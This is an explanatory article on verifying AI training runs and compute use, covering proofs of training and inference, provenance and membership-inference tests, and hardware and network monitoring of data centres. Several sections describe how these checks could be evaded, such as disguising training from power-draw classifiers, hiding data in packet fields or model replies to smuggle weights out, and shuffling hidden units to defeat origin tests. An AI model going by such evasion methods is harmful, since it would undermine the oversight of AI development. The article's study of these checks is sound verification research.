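Some researchers prove a property of the finished model rather than each step of training. The proof then takes the same amount of computation whether training took a thousand updates or a million.

For simple models, that can be almost as good as proving the training. Tan and colleagues prove that a model is close to the mathematically best one for the committed data. Their method covers convex problems, such as logistic regression, in which the error has a single valley and every successful training run ends near the same place. The single-weight model above shows why such a proof can be short. Its error, (2w − 10)², has the gradient 8w − 40 and its lowest point at w = 5. The gradient changes by 8 for each unit of w, so a gradient of −0.8 at the final weight shows that the weight is within 0.8/8 = 0.1 of the best value, however it was reached.

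A proof that the model is close to the best one for the committed data addresses the problem of a developer choosing the random seed. It also limits the effect of undeclared data, since a model that such data had pulled far from the best one would fail. It doesn't show how much computation the developer used or whether the committed data was itself poisoned. This kind of proof isn't available for large neural networks, because their training problems aren't convex and have many good solutions that behave differently on rare inputs.

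*zkLLMPoT* works for language models but proves much less, despite having "proof of training" in its name. Liang and colleagues prove the score that a committed model achieves on texts the auditor chooses. The score can measure how well the model predicts ordinary text, how differently it treats two groups, or how easily it predicts a particular document, which is a common sign of memorisation. They benchmarked separate operations rather than a complete audit. For 512 tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model, the parts they tested took 131 seconds to prove and under half a second to check. The proof does not show how the weights were produced, so it would still be valid if the developer had copied them from a competitor or trained them on data it promised to exclude. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) also certifies a property of the model rather than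 its training process. It certifies that the model should perform well on new data, without trusting the developer to have followed any particular training steps.

In *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, Ngo and Kim (2026) consider a user who worries that a model's training data didn't resemble their own. They treat training as a series of questions about averages, such as the average gradient over the data. Each question can depend on earlier answers, so answers taken repeatedly from one sample start to overfit it, and learning therefore requires a lot of data. For k questions, the best methods need a sample whose size grows roughly with √k.

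The certificate lists the answers to the questions the training algorithm asks about its data. A user reruns the algorithm, takes each answer from the list, and checks all of them against a fresh sample of their own. Because the list was fixed before the user drew that sample, the answers can't depend on it, and the sample size only has to grow with log k rather than √k, where k is the number of questions. For a million questions, √k is 1,000 and the natural logarithm of k is about 14. If the check passes, the model is valid for the user's data, even if the developer trained it on quite different data.

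These certificates deliberately leave open which data the developer used. They reduce the data the user needs but not the computation, because the user has to simulate the whole algorithm. They would also be enormous for a language model. If each weight's gradient counts as one question, 100,000 updates to 2 billion weights require 2 × 10¹⁴ answers, or 200 terabytes at one byte per answer. The paper is theoretical, and its main theorem for randomized algorithms covers only those that draw fresh random numbers in a fixed number of rounds, whereas ordinary training draws them throughout.

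Proofs of differentially private training fall between proofs about the training process and proofs about the resulting model. Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can affect the model. The usual method shrinks each record's gradient if it exceeds a set length, adds up the gradients, and adds random noise. A proof has to show that the developer limited the gradients and added noise at every update, and didn't choose convenient noise. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier method that could take on the order of 100 hours on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Xia and colleagues report that a newer system, VeriDP, takes 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per record on one processor core for networks with up to 11.2 million parameters. Such a proof would support a privacy promise but not a claim that the records were lawful or accurate. The privacy limit also applies to each record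 rather than each person, so someone whose writing appears in a thousand documents gets much weaker protection than the stated limit suggests.

### Could anyone prove a frontier training run?

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) argues that the enormous costs come from how researchers have built these systems and aren't inherent in the idea. It describes a design for pre-training dense models, in which every weight takes part in processing every token. It estimates that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, and that the design would add 2–10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model like Llama 3.1. An earlier governance study had put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs at around 500,000 times.

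The design works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that fixes the training specification, the dataset, the starting weights and any promised limits, such as a maximum number of operations.
2. During training, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every update, and the developer publishes these hashes in a chain. Devices that the auditor has installed on the network cables separately hash the messages between machines.
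3. The auditor signs the end of the chain so that nobody can change it, and then picks updates and positions to check at random.
4. The developer reloads the stored weights and repeats those updates to recover the values.
5. The developer proves that the values match the published hashes and that the arithmetic is right at the chosen positions. The auditor never sees the values or the model's architecture.

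The network devices matter because the developer makes all the other hashes. Without an independent record, the developer could invent a consistent set of numbers for a run that never took place.

The design also differs from earlier systems by proving the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs actually perform. It represents each number as a sign, an exponent and a string of digits, and uses constraints to check that the GPU multiplied, added and rounded the numbers by the standard rules. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate about 90 constraints for each multiplication and addition. The method works only if the developer can repeat an update bit for bit.

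Sampling then reduces the checking time from years to hours. Running 2,048 tokens through the model and computing the gradients takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ multiplications, or 2.2 × 10¹⁷ constraints. At a billion constraints per second, the assumed speed of a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, checking them all would take seven years. The paper's figure for the full check is about 25 times higher, which doesn't fit its other numbers. Checking 4,605 random entries in most of the matrix products reduces the total to 2.6 × 10¹³ constraints, which would take seven hours and cost about $14,000.

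No one has built such a proof. The evidence for each part of the design varies a great deal:

| Part of the design | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Making updates exactly repeatable | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight GPUs: 1.6% slower for 2,048-token texts, 8.2% for 8,192 |
| Doing the same when GPUs in one machine share each layer | Measured: 64–89% loss of communication speed; the proposed remedy is a design |
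| Hashing intermediate values | A test program added 1.6–3.3%; the estimate assumes 0.5–1.5% |
| Constraints per multiplication | Estimated at 90, with a range of 50 to 150 |
| Proving speed | Assumed, and possibly optimistic, by the researchers' own account |
| Matching network messages to values in the model | Unsolved |
| Proof of a complete training update | Not built |

The cost estimate also assumes that only a small part of the training run is proved. The proposed budget for a run of 100,000 updates is about $326,000, which covers 10 full checks, 600 checks of one or a few layers, and 10,000 checks of single operations. If the run costs $100 million, each update costs $1,000 to make and $14,000 to prove, so proving every update would cost $1.4 billion. Most of the improvement over earlier estimates therefore comes from sampling, which can miss a false update just as partial replay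 can. If one update is false, the ten full checks have a 0.01% chance of including it.

Within an update, checking 4,605 samples is nearly certain to reveal a change that affects 1% of the entries in a matrix. A change to one entry in 100,000 would go undetected 95% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that their argument for catching changes below 1% isn't a proof. They allow for 500 to 1,000 full checks to guard against a developer who might cheat anywhere. These checks would cost $7–14 million and could more than double the headline overhead.

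The $14,000 figure also assumes an update on 2,048 tokens, while the running example uses a million. Each weight's gradient is a sum over all the tokens, so checking one entry would require adding a million terms. If the number of samples stayed the same, the paper's method would need about 15 times as many constraints, and a full check would cost about $200,000.

The design looks much stronger for claims about the amount of computation. Someone who secretly trains for more updates than declared produces more network traffic, which the auditor's devices can count without any proof. Someone who trains on α times as much data as declared has to use batches that aren't in the committed dataset, and Q random checks of the batches would catch them with probability

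1 − α^(−Q)

Detecting a doubling of the data with 99% confidence would take seven checks. In the running example, the benchmark questions add only a millionth to the dataset, so by the same formula, detecting them with 99% confidence would take 4.6 million checks. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a proof limited to computation would cost only $15,000–25,000.

Even with better engineering, the design would not cover much of current practice, including reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centres, and mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only some of the weights. The researchers regard these as extensions, though they say that mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning are increasingly important at the frontier. They call a proof of the gradient calculation the riskiest step. Kaizen demonstrated such a proof for a model with 10 million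 parameters in 2024, although the researchers' outlook says nobody has done so for a model with at least a million. Nobody has yet produced one for a complete language model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

Measurements by Xia and colleagues give more reasons for caution about the timetable. They made four changes to the code of zkLLM, which proves that a language model produced a given output, but total proving time only fell from 29.1 seconds to 29.0, because some changes slowed it down almost as much as others sped it up. Of 20 published hardware designs for faster proofs, only three had been tested on a neural network, and none on a language model. They also noticed that altered weights still passed the check in the version of zkLLM they modified, because the code didn't tie the weights to the statement it proved. A verifier therefore needs the program to be correct, even if the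 mathematics is sound.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues make a plausible case that a developer could let outsiders catch large lies about a frontier training run without revealing the model. They haven't shown that anyone can prove such a run from start to finish. An auditor who is allowed to see the weights can have similar odds of catching these lies by replaying randomly chosen updates, which takes about as much compute as the original updates did. The proofs are mainly worth the extra compute when the parties can't agree on such an auditor.

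### Linking a certified model to its answers

A training certificate is of little use to someone who talks to a model over the internet and can't tell which model is replying. Proofs of which model produced a reply have advanced faster than proofs of training. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that generates such proofs. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights and attaches a proof to each reply. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

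Anthropic and its academic and industry collaborators tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. One high-end GPU could prove about 110 tokens per second, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check on an ordinary 24-thread processor. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an older system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. Anthropic says its own model, Claude, produced the improvements, according to Enter.co's *FlashProve*.

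The proofs still take about 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. They also cover a restricted case. Infobae lists a limit of 1,024 tokens, a third-party version of the model compressed to four bits per weight, whole-number arithmetic, and no random choice of words. The architecture isn't secret. Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code match exactly.

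The overhead of 70 to 95 times does not carry over to training. FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to commit to the weights and can reuse that commitment for some 16 million requests, but training changes the weights at every update. Committing to them again each time would take more than seven years for 100,000 updates. A training proof also has to cover the gradients and the optimizer. Even if researchers solved these problems without adding to the overhead, proving Olmo 3's largest run would cost $190–260 million.

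FlashProve could, however, supply the last link between a certified training run and the replies that users receive. The complete chain would need:

1. a training certificate that ends in a commitment to the finished weights
2. evidence that the company compressed those weights, and no others, to make the version it serves
3. a public commitment to the compressed weights
4. a proof for each reply that those weights produced it

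The training certificate covers only the uncompressed weights, so without the second item nothing would connect the certificate to the reply proofs. The developer could prove the compression in zero knowledge, or let a trusted auditor repeat it and compute both commitments. Either would be needed only once for each released version, so this would take much less computation than proving the training.

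A company could commit to all its replies as it sent them and prove only those that customers or an auditor later picked at random. Proving one reply in a thousand would add 7–10% to GPU time. Random checks at that rate would reliably expose a company that often substituted a cheaper model, but not one that did so for a handful of chosen users. There are no plans to deploy FlashProve at Anthropic or any other laboratory, according to UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*.

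## What the finished model reveals about its training data

Training leaves traces in a model's weights, and outsiders can look for them even if the developer kept no signed log and produced no proof. Right after an update on a batch of text, the model predicts that text slightly better than similar text it has never seen. This advantage is largest just after the update and fades as training continues. It is too small to detect reliably in one passage, because some passages are easier to predict than others, but it can be measured over thousands.

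Tests for these traces start from a null hypothesis, the explanation the tester hopes to rule out, such as that a model is unrelated to a certain dataset. The tester computes a number from the evidence, called the test statistic. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as extreme if the null hypothesis is true. With a p-value of 0.01, an unrelated model would produce a result at least this extreme in about one test out of a hundred.

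### Checking a claimed order of training data

Choi and colleagues designed a test for a verifier who has the dataset, the order in which the developer claims to have used it, and the checkpoints. They measure how well a checkpoint W has memorised a text d as

M(d, W) = average error on held-out texts − error on d

The verifier then computes how much this value rose between consecutive checkpoints. It should rise most for texts the developer used in that interval.

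The null hypothesis is that the texts claimed for an interval fit its checkpoint no better than texts drawn at random from the whole dataset. The verifier finds the median rise for the whole dataset, samples some texts from the interval, and counts how many rose by more than the median. Under the null hypothesis, each text has a 50% chance of doing so. If 70 out of 100 do, the p-value is about 0.00004.

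Choi and colleagues report no p-values from this test, and their evidence is mostly plots. They trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 8.8 billion tokens and examined three published models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. On average, memorisation of a text peaked at the checkpoint immediately after the training interval that included it. The pattern was clearer in larger models. In the smallest model, it had almost disappeared by the end of training, when the learning rate was low. Checking 1% of the data this way takes about 1.3% as much computation as training.

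The developer has to prepare for this test before training by hashing the whole dataset and using the hash as the seed for the starting weights and the data order. If it later swaps in a cleaner dataset, even a one-bit difference produces a completely different order, which won't match the checkpoints. The seed also determines which texts to hold out, so the verifier gets a random comparison group.

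A verifier can use the same measurements to detect skipped data. Suppose the verifier sets a threshold for the rise in memorisation so that 10% of held-out texts fall below it. If the developer skipped half of an interval, the skipped texts would behave like held-out ones, so at least 5% of the interval's texts should fall below the threshold. If only 0.5% do, the developer skipped at most about 5% of the interval. In 20 repetitions with GPT-2, this estimate consistently separated honest intervals from ones with as little as 5% missing. For the smallest Pythia model, it didn't give a useful limit on how much data was skipped.

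### Testing whether a model came from a known training run

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) considers a developer who suspects that someone else's chatbot is built on its open-weight model. (A palimpsest is a parchment that still shows traces of earlier writing.) The null hypothesis is that the chatbot's model is independent of the developer's training run. The tester needs the developer's training data, in the order it was used, and the ability to query the suspect model, but does not need the suspect model's weights.

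The tester measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each of many training passages. The test statistic is the rank correlation between those probabilities and the passages' positions in the training order. If the suspect model descends from the developer's, later passages should tend to have higher probabilities.

The p-values are exact because the developer shuffled its data. Five passages can come in 120 orders, so an unrelated model's ranking of them by probability has a 1 in 120 chance of matching the training order. This holds whatever the passages contain, because even a famous passage to which every model assigns a high probability is as likely to come early in training as late.

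For n passages with a rank correlation of ρ, the tester gets the p-value by comparing

t = ρ√((n − 2)/(1 − ρ²))

with a standard statistical distribution. The correlations in the experiments were typically between 0.001 and 0.1. With 10,000 passages, a correlation of 0.01 gives t = 1 and a p-value of about 0.16, which is no evidence of anything. With a million passages, the same correlation gives t = 10 and a p-value of about 10⁻²³. Subtracting the scores of a model known to be unrelated makes the test about ten times more efficient, because it removes much of the difference between easy and hard passages.

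Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 29 models that other people had fine-tuned from Pythia and 12 fine-tuned from OLMo, an earlier family from the makers of Olmo 3. The p-value was 10⁻⁸ or less for all but four of the Pythia models. Three of those four escaped detection only because fine-tuning had made them much worse at predicting text than the original. For the OLMo models, every p-value was below 10⁻⁴, and all but three were below 10⁻¹³. The test also worked, though less strongly, when the researchers assumed that the suspect service returned only text and they had to estimate the probabilities.

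The test also exposed an apparent error in the documentation of a widely used research model. The 2.8-billion-parameter "deduplicated" Pythia model was supposed to have been trained on a version of its dataset with duplicates removed, but its outputs matched the training order of the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰). Outsiders could discover this only because the developers had published the exact order of their training data.

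A dishonest accuser could abuse the method by querying a competitor's model first and then inventing a training order that fits its answers, which would produce a tiny but meaningless p-value. A court or auditor should therefore require evidence that the accuser committed to the data order before the suspect model existed. The accuser needn't reveal the whole dataset, since Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest running the test on a part that the accuser is willing to disclose, such as the order of its Wikipedia articles.

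Detecting the source of a piece of text without access to the model is much harder. One version of the test counts short phrases that the text shares with each part of the training data. Even for text taken straight from the original model, the median p-value was 0.3 with 640,000 tokens and 0.00026 with 19.2 million. Another version repeats the last part of the original training run with the data reshuffled, then checks whether the original model assigns the text an unusually high probability compared with the retrained copies. With a 7-billion-parameter model and 640 tokens of text, the median p-value was about 0.001, but a quarter of trials gave more than 0.06. In tests on tiny models, this version stopped working after fine-tuning on 1% as many documents as the original training used.

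### Testing whether two models share an origin

Outsiders who have the weights of two models can test whether the models share an origin, even without training records. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests the null hypothesis that the two sets of weights are independent, which is true if the models started from separate random weights.

The method relies on the arbitrary numbering of a network's hidden units, the small computing elements inside each layer. Swapping units 3 and 7, along with their connections, doesn't change the model's output. Fine-tuning keeps the numbering, so unit 3 in a fine-tuned copy still resembles unit 3 in the original. In an unrelated model, the unit most similar to the original's unit 3 could be anywhere in the layer.

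The tester pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and measures how well the paired numbers agree. In a layer of ten units, two unrelated models would have a 1 in 3.6 million chance of agreeing perfectly. Real layers have thousands of units, and the tester can combine the results from every layer.

Zhu and colleagues ran this test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture, and correctly identified the 69 related pairs. Many of the p-values were too small to represent with ordinary 64-bit numbers. One of the related models had received 750 billion tokens of further training, more than a third of the original amount. The researchers also trained two models on the same data from different random starts, and the test did not classify them as related.

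Anyone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that matches the two models' units twice, using two sets of weights that a shuffle would have to rearrange in the same way, and checks whether the matches agree. This test doesn't give exact p-values, but its results on the 141 unrelated model pairs were distributed as real p-values would be, and every related pair scored almost zero. It still worked after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch, and it can compare models with different architectures.

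A verifier could use these tests to check a developer's claim to have started from random weights, but only against suspected parent models whose weights the verifier has. The tests don't show which model came first, or whether both were derived from a third. They also classify a model trained on another model's outputs as independent, so they would miss a predecessor that supplied only training data.

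### Why undeclared data escapes

Suppose the developer of the 2-billion-parameter model trained on everything it declared and also on the benchmark. The declared texts would leave their usual traces, so the model would pass the order test. Tests of a model's origin wouldn't reveal the extra training either, because their results are meant to hold after further training. One OLMo model still matched its original data order, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰, after training on another 544 billion tokens, far more than the benchmark's 100,000.

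Choi and colleagues confirmed this weakness by adding undeclared data to one interval of a GPT-2 run, first 50% more web text and, separately, 5% more code. Their memorisation test showed no difference in either case. The weights moved unusually far in that interval, though, and repeating the training for that interval exposed the mismatch. Because small additions can still go undetected, the researchers say their methods can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors.

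Liu and Sharma later compared this kind of statistical check with their own system, which repeats 1% of updates during training. Only their system could reliably detect added data. The comparison is a little unfair to Choi and colleagues, whose full protocol also repeats suspicious intervals, but it does show that their statistical test, which takes little compute, can't replace repeating parts of the training.

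### Can membership inference prove anything?

An investigator who suspects that a developer used a particular text can test for that text directly. This is called membership inference, which Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) studied as a privacy risk in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. In the simplest form, the investigator concludes that the model was trained on the text if the model predicts it unusually well. But it is hard to know how well the model would have predicted the text without training on it.

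The test's false-positive rate is the probability that it would wrongly identify a model as having trained on the text. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody outside the company can know this rate for a large commercial model. Estimating it directly would require training new models without the text, which is too expensive, and outsiders don't know what else was in the data. Researchers have tried to find substitutes for those models, but Zhang and colleagues object to each of them.

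One substitute is a set of texts written after the developer stopped collecting data. But newer texts mention newer events, and may be harder for a model to predict for that reason alone. Choosing texts from just before and just after the cut-off date reduces this problem, but then the test covers only a narrow period. The developer may also have last collected a given source a year before the cut-off, in which case the test would miss any training on that source's older articles.

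Another proposal is to compare a published text with unpublished drafts, but publishing a text also changes other texts, which the model may have learned from. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because reviews, fan sites and Wikipedia articles use that name.

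*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that tests for whether a text or image was in a model's training data often flag ones that merely resemble something in it. The paper points out that a company accused in court could demonstrate this and discredit the auditor's evidence. A model trained on many exam questions similar to those in a benchmark might also appear to have been trained on the benchmark itself, even if its developer had carefully excluded it.

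These objections seem to rule out ordinary membership inference as proof against a developer that shares nothing, but an auditor could still reasonably use a suspicious result to decide which records to demand.

The objections don't apply if someone made a random choice before training and recorded it. A benchmark's publisher could draw one random string from a list of 1,000 and hide it in the file. If the model later ranks the real string among the k most predictable on the list, the false-positive rate is at most

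k / 1,000

so a place in the top ten gives a rate of at most 1%. The unused strings are a true control group, because the publisher could just as easily have picked any of them. Kuditipudi and colleagues' test is sound for the same reason, with the shuffled order as the random choice.

Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of evidence. A publisher can watermark its text by slightly favouring a secret, randomly chosen set of words, then check whether those words are also unusually frequent in the model's output. Or an investigator can use a short prompt to get the model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

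None of this can show that a developer left the benchmark out of the training data. The developer could delete the hidden string and train on the questions, or the model could learn from the questions without memorising the string well enough for anyone to detect it.

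## Detecting training that was not declared

Even a perfect certificate covers only one training run. The developer of the 2-billion-parameter model could train it honestly, get the certificate, and then train the finished model on the benchmark. By the formula C = 6ND, one pass through the benchmark's 100,000 tokens takes 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations, which one high-end processor can do in a few seconds. The extra training changes the weights, so anyone who downloads the model can see that its hash no longer matches the certificate. Someone who uses the model over the internet can't detect the change unless the developer also proves which weights produced each reply.

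A hash gives no protection against a second model. A company could certify a clean run while secretly training a more capable model elsewhere, and the certificate would still be true. It could use the secret model internally or have it write training data for the certified one. To rule this out, a verifier needs a complete list of the company's large computations, and the only practical way to get one is to start from the chips. Few companies make them, and each can do a limited number of operations a day. If a verifier knows which chips a company owns and what they did, a secret run must show up as work outside the declared jobs. Adding up chip-hours isn't enough, because a company could hide a second run in the idle time of an ordinary one.

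### Signs of training in the power supply

The cheapest evidence to collect is a data centre's power draw, which can be measured from outside the machines. During training, the chips all repeat the same kind of update in step, so the power draw rises and falls at a steady rate. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models how inference, which is running a finished model to answer requests, could mask this rhythm. The mix of requests changes at every step, so inference spreads its power fluctuations over a broad band of frequencies. In the paper's model, inference puts more power into the relevant band than training does, but its peaks stand out only about a tenth as much.

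*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tests a classifier on recordings of real workloads. The classifier recognised at least 94% of undisguised training in every setting. The paper also tests four disguises, including slowing the chips down, splitting the weight update into chunks and mixing in decoy inference, and measures how much each one slows training.

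Such signals could expose training at a data centre that claims it only serves customers. They are much less useful when the company has declared some training, because a forbidden run produces the same rhythm as a permitted one.

### Snapshots from the chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to find out which models the chips had trained. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind described in 2022.) It works like this:

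1. At random moments, a chip's firmware, its built-in control software, freezes the chip for an instant. It copies the model weights in the chip's memory to the owner's storage and keeps a hash of the copy.
2. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and checkpoints.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips. They check each serial number, look for physical tampering and read the stored hashes.
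4. For each hash, the owner has to produce a transcript that leads to those weights, and the two sides check it by partial replay.
5. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that an owner can't keep some off the list.

Snapshots have to be taken at random times, or the owner could load innocuous weights just before each one. A large model is spread over many chips, so each snapshot catches only one piece of it. One piece is enough to identify the run, because it contains millions or billions of numbers that no other run would plausibly produce. The inspectors therefore need to find only one of the chips that took part.

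Suppose the rules forbid runs of more than 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations and a company secretly does twice that. Snapshots from the first half prove nothing, because the run was still legal. If the second half takes a year, it occupies at least 314 H100s, a type of NVIDIA data-centre GPU that can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second. The company owns 100,000 of them. Each logs a snapshot every ten days on average, so the chance that a chip has logged at least one in the past 30 days is 1 − e⁻³, or 95%. One random inspection finds evidence with probability

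(314 / 100,000) × 0.95 ≈ 0.00298

and n inspections all miss it with probability (1 − 0.00298)ⁿ. This falls to 10% when n is 771, so inspectors who examine about 63 chips a month have a 90% chance of catching the run. Shavit gives the yearly number for other cases:

| Operations beyond the limit | Inspections if the owner has 100,000 chips | Inspections if the owner has 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
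| 3.1 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

The number of inspections needed depends on what share of the chips the secret run uses, so large runs are easy to catch and small ones are nearly impossible to catch. Shavit also considers a single worldwide inspectorate overseeing 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

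The verifier has to trust the firmware, which the chip maker writes and signs, and Shavit concedes that the maker and the owner might collude. An owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its security features, but probably not without leaving visible damage, which the physical inspections are meant to find.

Shavit presents a high-level design that depends on solving several open problems. One is that the same chips are also used for climate modelling and other scientific work, and the firmware cannot reliably distinguish these jobs from model training. Until it can, some chips have to be exempt. The guarantee then covers only the chips that the owner agrees to submit, which is a serious weakness if the owner is suspected of hiding training.

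### Recording everything that leaves the building

Several newer designs monitor a data centre's cables instead of its chips, because a secret model is of little use if its owner can't get the weights or the answers out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that would sit on every link between a data centre and the outside world. It hashes all traffic in both directions and sends the verifier only the hashes, while the owner stores the traffic. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the owner has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the declared computation to check whether it produces the recorded output. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

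The verifier worries that the device will hash something other than the real traffic, and the owner worries that it will send out more than hashes. Cankaya and colleagues use optical splitters, pieces of fused glass fibre that copy a light signal and contain no electronics, so that the two parties don't both have to trust one processor. The owner gets a copy of everything the device sends to the verifier, recomputes the hashes and compares them.

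Internet traffic also carries arbitrary numbers, such as a connection's starting sequence number. An owner could hide messages in these numbers, so the device overwrites them with random values. To generate each value, both sides commit to a number and then reveal it, and the device combines the two numbers so that neither side controls the result. The device also releases packets on a fixed schedule, because an owner could send a message by varying the gaps between them.

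Even so, some information gets through, and most of it goes through the model's own replies. Rounding differences mean that a replay may not reproduce a reply exactly, and a verifier who tolerates small differences leaves the owner some choice of words. Cankaya and colleagues put the hidden capacity at about 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens per second, that comes to

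200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

which would carry a one-terabyte model out of the building in under three days. By comparison, an owner who faked hardware failures at the normal rate could send only about a thousand bits a day. The remedy is to make replay exact. This looks feasible for inference, since DeepSeek has published software that gives identical results from run to run and reports little loss of speed.

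The parts have precedents, but Cankaya and colleagues say that the whole setup still needs empirical validation. Their simulation handled 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. They expect a small team to need a few months to build a demonstration device. The design also assumes that guards and sensors rule out every other way of getting a signal out, such as radio or the power line. It doesn't stop secret computation inside the building, so a cheat who needs only a short answer from a hidden model could still get it out.

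### Repeating the work in isolation

Hashes are useful only if someone can check the data behind them without stealing it. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a complete system for two rival states that each expect the other to cheat. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. In this system, network taps surround groups of chips, and the owner should be able to use what entered a group to explain everything that leaves it.

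Checking takes place inside the owner's data centre, in a room with no outside connection except a few controlled links. The room holds at least three separate computer systems: one that the owner trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. All three receive the same randomly chosen records, repeat the computation and compare their verdicts. Nothing leaves the room unless the verdicts match, and if they show no problem, the output contains little more than the hashes checked.

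Neither government would trust a modern GPU from the other's supply chain, and simple chips that a government can fully inspect are too slow to run a language model. Cankaya proposes using a simple, trusted device that holds the owner's claimed result and passes only the inputs to a fast commercial GPU. Even if the GPU contains malicious circuits, it can't forge a matching result because it never receives the claimed one.

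The verifier could also test whether a machine has room for a hidden model by filling the machine's memory with random data and then requesting random pieces of it back within a deadline. If the machine had overwritten some of the data to make room for a model, it couldn't answer in time. Cankaya estimates that this test takes tens of minutes for the main memory of a large group of machines and hours for their built-in drives.

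Network taps are easier to use for inference than for training. Chips serving a model can work in groups of a few hundred that exchange only text and files with the outside. During training, chips constantly exchange gradients over much faster internal links, so the taps must either surround the whole cluster or sample those links. Engineers are still testing whether optical splitters work at such speeds.

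Stock exchanges and telephone companies already tap and record their networks, and a university team has built a high-speed device that scrubs packet headers. Cankaya has written software that exactly reproduces the arithmetic of a 4-billion-parameter model. The complete system is a design that no one has built yet, and Cankaya published the draft to invite corrections.

One open problem is how the parties should respond when a hash doesn't match. The cause could be cheating, a software bug or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. If the parties usually accept "malfunction" as an excuse, cheaters will use it, but if they treat every bug as a violation, the agreement won't last long.

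### Showing that a data centre is not training

A verifier may only need to know that a data centre isn't training a frontier model. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a 2026 ICML paper, proposes protocols for showing this without revealing confidential information or preventing the owner from serving customers. A compartmentalized workload is, roughly, one that splits into separate jobs, each with a small input, a small output and a limited amount of computation. The paper argues that inference naturally has this property and that frontier training can't have it.

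A reply to a million-token request depends on the fixed model and a few megabytes of text. A training update depends on the weights and optimizer state that the previous update left behind. For a trillion parameters at 12 bytes each, that state takes up 12 terabytes, several million times the size of the text. A company that split its training into small jobs would have to carry this state from one job to the next, which the size limits would prevent.

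The verifier still has to trust that it has seen all the traffic, but it doesn't have to read any of it. The paper also argues that no training method could pass, including methods designed to do so. Covering every future method is much harder than showing that today's methods fail, so attempts to break the protocols will matter more here than for the other designs.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a cruder version that needs no replay. The company, which hopes to supply such systems, would divide a data centre into racks of 72 GPUs, limit each rack's outside connection to a gigabit per second, and send requests to racks at random so that racks couldn't easily pass work to one another. It estimates that secretly training a model with 60 trillion parameters, ten times its guess for the current frontier, would take at least 350 times as many GPUs or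 350 times as long. Anthropic's model Claude generated the analysis behind that estimate, and nobody has yet built the system or tried to break it.

A rough calculation suggests that limiting the connection's bandwidth would hinder the training of very large models but might do little to stop somebody from training a smaller one. At four bytes per number, the gradient for a 60-trillion-parameter model takes up 240 terabytes and would need 22 days to pass through the connection. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, assumes that a cheat can compress such exchanges 150-fold, based on a published training run of a 72-billion-parameter model. That would cut the 22 days to under four hours, although a rack still couldn't hold the training state of so large a model. A trillion-parameter model would fit, and its compressed gradient would take less than four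 minutes to send. Lucid Computing accepts that its guarantees are weaker below the frontier.

### Governance processors

FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) would place a second processor beside each AI accelerator, in a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor could monitor the data going in and out, count operations and block work that broke a rule. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) says the design would be fully open and robust even against tampering by states. The parties to an agreement would set and update the rules together, which could include a limit on the size of training runs.

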